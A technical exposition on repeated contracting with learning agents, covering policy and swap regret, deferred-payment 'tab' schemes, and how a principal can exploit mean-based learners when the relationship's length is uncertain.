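The principal is the learner here. She picks agents with a bandit algorithm and sees only the return of the agent she chose. The agents are strategic. They know her algorithm and care about being chosen again, though they may have wrong beliefs about the market.

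Collina and colleagues represent an agent's right to leave by letting it choose zero effort in all remaining rounds. If zero effort costs nothing and produces zero return, an agent that best responds always expects a payoff of at least zero, even when its beliefs are wrong. This condition concerns expected future payoffs, unlike the guarantee that a no-regret agent gets.

Several strategic agents can have many equilibria, including ones in which they threaten each other or collude. Collina and colleagues focus on equilibria in which each agent responds to market conditions but not to the other agents' past actions. They prove that there is always an equilibrium of this kind in which no agent randomises. An agent that randomised its effort could do at least as well by choosing the average effort instead. The probability of each return would stay the same, because it is linear in effort, and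 the agent's expected cost would be no higher, because each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

### What the principal can guarantee

Ordinary regret compares the principal's payoff with what each agent would have returned had it behaved the same way. But an agent that knows it will keep the job might work less, or more, than one that has to compete. Collina and colleagues therefore use *policy regret*, which compares the principal's payoff with what she would have earned by promising the best single agent the same contract for all $T$ rounds, taking into account how that agent would have responded to the promise.

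A principal with ordinary regret of at most $R(T)$ also has policy regret of at most $R(T)$ if her algorithm is *monotone*. An algorithm is monotone if raising an agent's return in one round, with everything else unchanged, never makes the algorithm less likely to choose that agent in any later round. An agent competing for the job then has no reason to work less than it would if the job were guaranteed, because raising its effort to that level can't reduce its expected payoff in the current round or its chance of being chosen later.

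Using a monotone algorithm based on multiplicative weights, Collina and colleagues obtain a policy regret of at most

$$2\sqrt{k}\,(\log k)^{1/4}\,T^{3/4}$$

With $k = 5$ and a million rounds, this is about 0.16 per round, where returns range from −1 to 1. Halving it takes sixteen times as many rounds. The guarantee concerns the choice of agent and takes the contract as given, so it doesn't ensure that the principal has offered the best share.

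### Limited liability and the tab

A linear contract can violate limited liability when returns are negative. If a fund manager gets 10 per cent of the return above the index and falls short of the index by 50, the manager would owe the endowment 5. Collina and colleagues avoid this with a *tab*, extending a scheme that Sylvain Chassang proposed in 2013 for a single agent. The principal records the payment due under the linear contract in each round, positive or negative, and pays nothing until the end. She then pays the balance if it is positive and forgives it if it is negative.

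Forgiving debts can weaken incentives, because a manager who owes 5 near the end and has no realistic chance of earning it back gains nothing from further effort. The tab works almost like the linear contract only if the principal makes sure no agent ends up deeply in debt.

Ordinary low regret doesn't ensure this, because gains with one agent can offset her losses with another. Suppose she gives manager A 1,000 rounds and manager B another 1,000, with the following total returns.

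| | In the rounds given to A | In the rounds given to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | −60 | 40 |
| Always B | 0 | −60 | −60 |
| Always the index fund | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The principal: A, then B | 100 | −60 | 40 |

No fixed choice would have earned more than 40, so the principal has no regret. Yet manager B owes her 6 under a 10 per cent contract. Her swap regret is 60, because she would have earned 60 more by choosing the index fund whenever she chose B.

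An algorithm with low swap regret rules out large debts. Since the principal can't gain much by replacing any one agent with the outside option, the total return in each agent's rounds must be at least $-\text{SReg}(T)$. If each agent receives a share $\alpha$ of the return, no agent's expected debt exceeds $\alpha\,\text{SReg}(T)$. This published bound holds if the algorithm measures regret in returns. If it measures regret in what the principal keeps after paying the agent, the bound must be divided by $1-\alpha$. The argument depends on the principal having a costless outside option. If she had to hire one of the managers and they all did badly in B's rounds, she could have low swap regret while B ran up a large debt.

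The tab therefore changes each agent's expected payoff by at most $\alpha\,\text{SReg}(T)$. Any equilibrium under the true linear contract is still an approximate equilibrium under the tab, since no agent can gain more than this amount by changing its strategy. If the agents play such an equilibrium, the principal's policy regret per round still tends to zero, even though she never collects money from them.

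The principal needs an algorithm that is both monotone and no-swap-regret, and Blum and Mansour's standard method isn't monotone. Collina and colleagues give an example with three options and 100 rounds in which improving one option's result in the first round slightly lowers the chance that the algorithm picks it in the last, from about 1.15 to 1.14 per cent. A newer algorithm, TreeSwap, is monotone, and they adapt it for a principal who sees only the return of the agent she chose.

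Deferring payment can also reduce what limited liability costs the principal. In the running example, suppose she keeps a balance for the agent, adding 1 for each success and subtracting slightly less than 1/2 every round, and pays out any positive balance at the end. An agent that always takes action 3 receives slightly more than 1/2 per round, just enough to cover its cost. An agent that does nothing ends with a negative balance, which it doesn't have to pay, and one that always takes action 2 receives almost nothing for its effort. A rational agent that stays to the end therefore takes action 3, and the principal keeps almost the entire welfare of 1/2 per round. In effect, she sells the agent the project for a fee, which limited liability prevents when she settles up after every round.

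The agent receives nothing until the relationship ends. An agent that refused any work not covered by that round's payment would refuse in the first round. A no-regret agent that counted only the money it had received would soon learn to do nothing. The tab works only if the agent trusts the principal to pay at the end or its algorithm treats each entry on the tab as pay.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the principal can build up a large debt to the agents. She could instead pay any positive balance immediately, but her algorithm would then need low swap regret from every round through the last. Algorithms with this property exist, but Collina and colleagues know of none that is also monotone.

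## What the principal knows about the length of the relationship

In a free fall, the principal pays first and collects unpaid work later, so her plan depends on when the relationship ends. So far, we have assumed that she knows the exact number of rounds. Guruganesh and colleagues note that all earlier theoretical results on exploiting learning algorithms rely on the same assumption, and they analyze what happens without it.

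### Planning for the wrong end date

Suppose the principal in the running example expects $T$ rounds. She offers just above 2/3 until $T/2$ and nothing afterwards, but the relationship may end earlier or later than she planned.

| Play ends after | Principal's average | Agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| $T/2$ rounds | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| $T$ rounds | 5/12 (0.417) | 0 |
| $2T$ rounds | 5/24 (0.208) | 0 |

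If play ends at $T/2$, the principal has paid for the large effort in every round and never gets the free work. She still earns $R^*$, because 2/3 is one of the two best static contracts. If play continues past round $T$, action 2's total falls below zero, the agent switches to doing nothing, and she earns nothing more. Her average drops below $R^*$ if play lasts longer than $5T/4$.

She can avoid this loss by starting to pay again. If the relationship is still going at round $T$, she can offer slightly more than 1/3, which keeps the average share at 1/3 and the agent on action 2. She then earns 1/3 in each further round, and her average after $2T$ rounds is 3/8 instead of 5/24. Her total lead over the static contract stays at $T/12$, so her lead per round shrinks towards zero as the relationship continues.

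### Two theorems about an uncertain length

Now suppose the principal knows only that play will last between $T$ and $\gamma T$ rounds. (This $\gamma$ is not the parameter in the definition of mean-based.) She wants to beat the static contract by a fraction $\varepsilon$ for every possible length, so her expected total after $t$ rounds must be at least $(1+\varepsilon)R^*t$ for every $t$ in that range. She may choose her plan at random.

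Guruganesh and colleagues prove two results for linear contracts:

- For every $\varepsilon > 0$, the target becomes impossible once $\gamma$ is large enough.
- If a dynamic contract beats the static one when the length is known, then for every finite $\gamma$ the principal can still secure some $\varepsilon > 0$.

### Why a fixed lead has to run out

The agent works without pay during a free fall because the principal paid it well earlier. A high average share is therefore a stock that she builds up and later uses. To measure it, let $R(x)$ be the average reward from the action the agent prefers at a share of $x$, and define

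$$\psi(\alpha) = \int_0^{\alpha} R(x)\,dx$$

In the running example, $\psi$ is zero up to a share of 1/3, because the agent does nothing at those shares. It then rises with slope 1/2 and reaches 1/6 at a share of 2/3. The principal never gains by raising the average share above the highest breakpoint, so the most she can use is the value of $\psi$ at that breakpoint, written $\psi_{\max}$.

After $t$ rounds with an average share of $\bar\alpha_t$, the stock is $t\,\psi(\bar\alpha_t)$. The factor $t$ appears because an average over more rounds takes longer to bring down, and the agent works unpaid in the meantime.

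Consider a stretch of $\tau$ rounds in which the principal offers $\alpha$ and the agent takes action $i$, whose breakpoint is $b_i$.

1. The principal earns $(1-\alpha)R_i$ per round. The static contract at $b_i$ would earn $(1-b_i)R_i$, which is at most $R^*$. So her lead over the best static contract grows by at most $(b_i-\alpha)R_i\tau$.
2. The stock changes by $(\alpha-b_i)R_i\tau + \psi(b_i)\tau$. It falls if she pays much less than the breakpoint.
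3. When we add the two changes, the terms with $\alpha$ cancel and leave at most $\psi(b_i)\tau$. The average share is at least $b_i$ while the agent takes action $i$, so $\psi(b_i)$ is no larger than $\psi$ at the current average.

Adding up all the stretches gives a bound on her total lead $L_t$ after $t$ rounds:

$$L_t + t\,\psi(\bar\alpha_t) \;\le\; \int_0^t \psi(\bar\alpha_s)\,ds$$

After dividing by $t$, the bound states that her lead per round is at most the gap between the past average of $\psi$ and its current value. To stay ahead by $\varepsilon R^*$ per round, she has to keep $\psi$ at least that far below its own past average. But a value that stays below its average pulls the average down. If $m_t$ is the average of $\psi$ over the first $t$ rounds, then

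$$\frac{dm_t}{dt} = \frac{\psi(\bar\alpha_t) - m_t}{t} \;\le\; -\frac{\varepsilon R^*}{t}$$

Between round $T$ and round $\gamma T$, $m_t$ therefore falls by at least $\varepsilon R^* \ln\gamma$. It starts no higher than $\psi_{\max}$ and can't become negative, so the target is impossible if

$$\gamma > \exp\!\left(\frac{\psi_{\max}}{\varepsilon R^*}\right)$$

With $\psi_{\max} = 1/6$ and $R^* = 1/3$, the right-hand side is $\exp(1/(2\varepsilon))$, which is about 148 for a lead of 10 per cent and about 7.4 for a lead of 25 per cent. For the 10 per cent lead, every doubling of the length lowers the average by at least 0.023, and the average can fall by at most 0.167 in total, which allows about seven doublings. The argument also covers a principal who randomises, because the same inequalities hold in expectation.

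### How much of the lead survives

The bound is not tight. In the running example, the principal's best lead is 25 per cent even when she knows the length, so any uncertainty rules out that lead, even when $\gamma$ is far below 7.4. The calculations below are new and show how much she can secure in this example.

In this example, the lead plus the stock equals 1/6 for every round in which the agent has taken action 3, minus 1/3 for every round in which it has done nothing. It follows that the principal can't be ahead of the static contract while the agent is taking action 3, so she has to stop paying for it before round $T$. The best plan without randomising secures a lead of

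$$\varepsilon = \frac{1}{2(1+\gamma)}$$

For instance, if play will last between 1 million and 4 million rounds, the principal offers 2/3 for the first 800,000 rounds, nothing for the next 800,000 and 1/3 after that. She is 10 per cent ahead if play ends at 1 million or 4 million rounds, and further ahead if it ends in between.

The principal can secure the same 10 per cent lead in expectation at every date from one to eight million rounds by choosing at random when to stop paying. She stops after 500,000 rounds with probability 2/5, or after one, two or four million rounds with probability 1/5 each. She then pays nothing for the same number of rounds and offers 1/3 after that. Each doubling of $\gamma$ adds one more possible stopping date, so the expected lead is $1/(2(2+\log_2\gamma))$ when $\gamma$ is a power of two.

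| Longest length ÷ shortest | Lead from the best non-random plan | Lead from a random stopping date | Limit from the potential argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | none |
| 2 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 72% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 10% | 24% |
| 32 | 1.5% | 7.1% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 0.05% | 4.2% | 7.2% |

The potential argument is too generous for short ranges, but it is right that, with a random stopping date, the range over which the principal can hold a given lead grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. None of these plans ever leaves her worse off than the static contract would, except by the small amounts she pays to break ties and by the agent's learning errors.

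In this example, a 10 per cent uncertainty about the length lowers the lead only from 25 to 23.8 per cent, though Guruganesh and colleagues describe the loss from even mild uncertainty as significant. The principal loses most of her advantage only if she can't tell a relationship of one year from one of ten.

### When she can't wait at the static contract

The running example is unusually favourable because the fall ends at a share of 1/3, which is a best static contract. The principal can hold the average share there without losing her lead. In general, if a free fall ends at or above the best static contract, she can let the average share drop to that contract and hold it there. A lead of $\varepsilon$ at round $T$ is still at least $\varepsilon/\gamma$ at round $\gamma T$.

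A fall that ends lower causes more trouble if the relationship outlasts the plan. If the large effort costs 0.49 instead of 0.50, the best static contract offers about 0.647 and earns the principal 0.353 per round. A free fall down to 1/3 still beats that contract by about 0.071 per round at the planned end. But waiting at 1/3 after that earns only 0.333 per round, so she loses the whole lead by the time the relationship has run about 4.6 times its planned length.

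For such cases, Guruganesh and colleagues have the principal choose at random among free falls with different end dates. The fall with the latest end date gets the highest probability, because she earns the static payoff until that fall begins. Falls with earlier end dates get much lower probabilities, because she may earn nothing after they end. The guaranteed lead is positive for every $\gamma$, but it can be tiny. In the proof, each additional end date multiplies the lead by roughly $\varepsilon/4$, and the number of dates grows with $\log\gamma$.

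### When the principal knows the odds

Both theorems protect the principal against the worst possible length. She may instead know how likely each length is. Suppose the relationship in the running example has the same small chance of ending after every round and lasts $M$ rounds on average. If she stops paying at round $\sigma$, pays nothing until $2\sigma$ and offers 1/3 from then on, her expected lead over the static contract is

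$$\frac{M}{6}\left(e^{-\sigma/M} - e^{-2\sigma/M}\right)$$

Her expected lead is largest when $\sigma = M\ln 2$, or about $0.69M$. It is then $M/24$, which is 12.5 per cent of the $M/3$ she would expect from the static contract. She therefore keeps half the advantage she would have if she knew the exact length, although half of all such relationships end before she stops paying. The same calculation applies to a principal who expects the relationship to last but discounts future income at a constant rate.

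Guruganesh and colleagues point out that, by their first theorem, there is another distribution of lengths under which no plan gives the principal the lead $\varepsilon$, even if she knows the distribution.

### Adapting the plan during play

All the plans above are oblivious, meaning that the principal fixes them in advance, including any random choice of stopping date. An adaptive principal can also react to what she observes, but this doesn't help her when the length is unknown, because the agent's results contain no information about when the relationship will end. The impossibility theorem therefore covers adaptive principals too.

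Agents with bandit feedback are the one exception. For them, Guruganesh and colleagues adjust the definition of mean-based so that it limits only the overall probability that an action is far behind and the agent takes it. The guarantees for the principal still hold.

The upper limits carry over only in part, because their proof requires the agent to predict the principal's next contract. The agent can simulate a principal who follows a deterministic rule, or calculate the average contract under a random plan that she fixed in advance. But under bandit feedback it can't accurately predict a principal who both reacts to events and randomises as she goes. The proof doesn't settle whether such a principal could earn more, whether or not she knows how long the relationship will last.

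### What she has to know about the agent

The principal has to know that the agent is mean-based, but not which mean-based algorithm it uses. The same free-fall plan works against all of them in the long run, although the agent's exact threshold affects how many rounds it needs. In general games, even knowing the exact algorithm may not be enough, as Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's hardness result shows.

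Guruganesh and colleagues remark in a footnote that a principal who doesn't know the agent's costs and chances of success can easily learn them by sampling. That is reasonable for a mean-based agent but not for every no-regret agent. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar, 2025) studies an optimizer who doesn't know the learner's payoffs and wants to earn the Stackelberg value in each round on average. The paper constructs two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the optimizer uses, the learner has some no-regret algorithm that, in one of the games, holds the optimizer's total payoff below this target by an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

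A simple contract shows how an agent can do this. Suppose work always succeeds and resting always fails, success is worth 1, and work costs the agent either 0.2 or 0.6. The best static contract earns the principal 0.8 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, but she doesn't know which case she is in. If the cost is really 0.6, each round in which she tests a lower share costs her 0.4, so she can afford to test in only a vanishing fraction of the rounds. An agent with a cost of 0.2 can refuse every share below 0.6 during these tests. It gives up too little to have any regret per round in the long run, and the principal then pays it 0.6 for work that costs it 0.2. (If the tests went on for too long, the agent could switch to a standard algorithm, but a principal who tested for that long would lose too much against an agent with the higher cost.)

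A mean-based agent can't keep up this pretence. Suppose that over a million rounds it reliably avoids an action only when that action trails another by more than 1,000 in total payoff. If the principal offers a share of 0.5 from the start, an agent with a cost of 0.2 gains 0.3 more per round from working than from resting, so it has to start working after about 3,300 rounds. A known limit on the agent's regret would also be enough in this example, because an agent with regret of at most 3,000 could refuse a share of 0.5 in at most 10,000 rounds.

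Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for general games. The optimizer can secure the Stackelberg value in the long run if it can estimate the learner's payoffs accurately enough in a vanishing fraction of the rounds. It then commits to an action that leaves a margin for errors in the estimate, much as a principal pays slightly more than the breakpoint. They show that this is possible in two settings:

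- The learner has two actions and uses an "ascent" algorithm, which changes its behaviour in the direction that raises its payoff.
- The learner uses stochastic mirror ascent, a family of gradient methods, and the optimizer knows its step sizes and its regularizer (the function that determines how far the learner moves in response to a payoff).

Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* showing that an optimizer can also learn to steer an agent whose regret stays low over every stretch of rounds. But the optimizer in these games observes the learner's actions, whereas a principal usually sees only outcomes. The optimizer also aims only for the equivalent of $R^*$.

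To earn more than $R^*$ with a free fall, the principal also needs good estimates of the breakpoints, because they determine when the agent gives up. Suppose the small effort in the running example costs 0.2, but the principal believes it costs 1/6. She pays 2/3 for half of the rounds and expects the agent to work until the end. The agent stops working after five sixths of the rounds, and she averages 0.361 instead of 0.417.

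An adaptive principal can correct most of this mistake. When the successes stop, the average share so far is 0.4, which is the agent's true breakpoint for the small effort. If she offers slightly more than 0.4 from then on, the agent goes back to work and her average payoff rises to about 0.411. The best static contract for the agent's true costs gives her 0.4.
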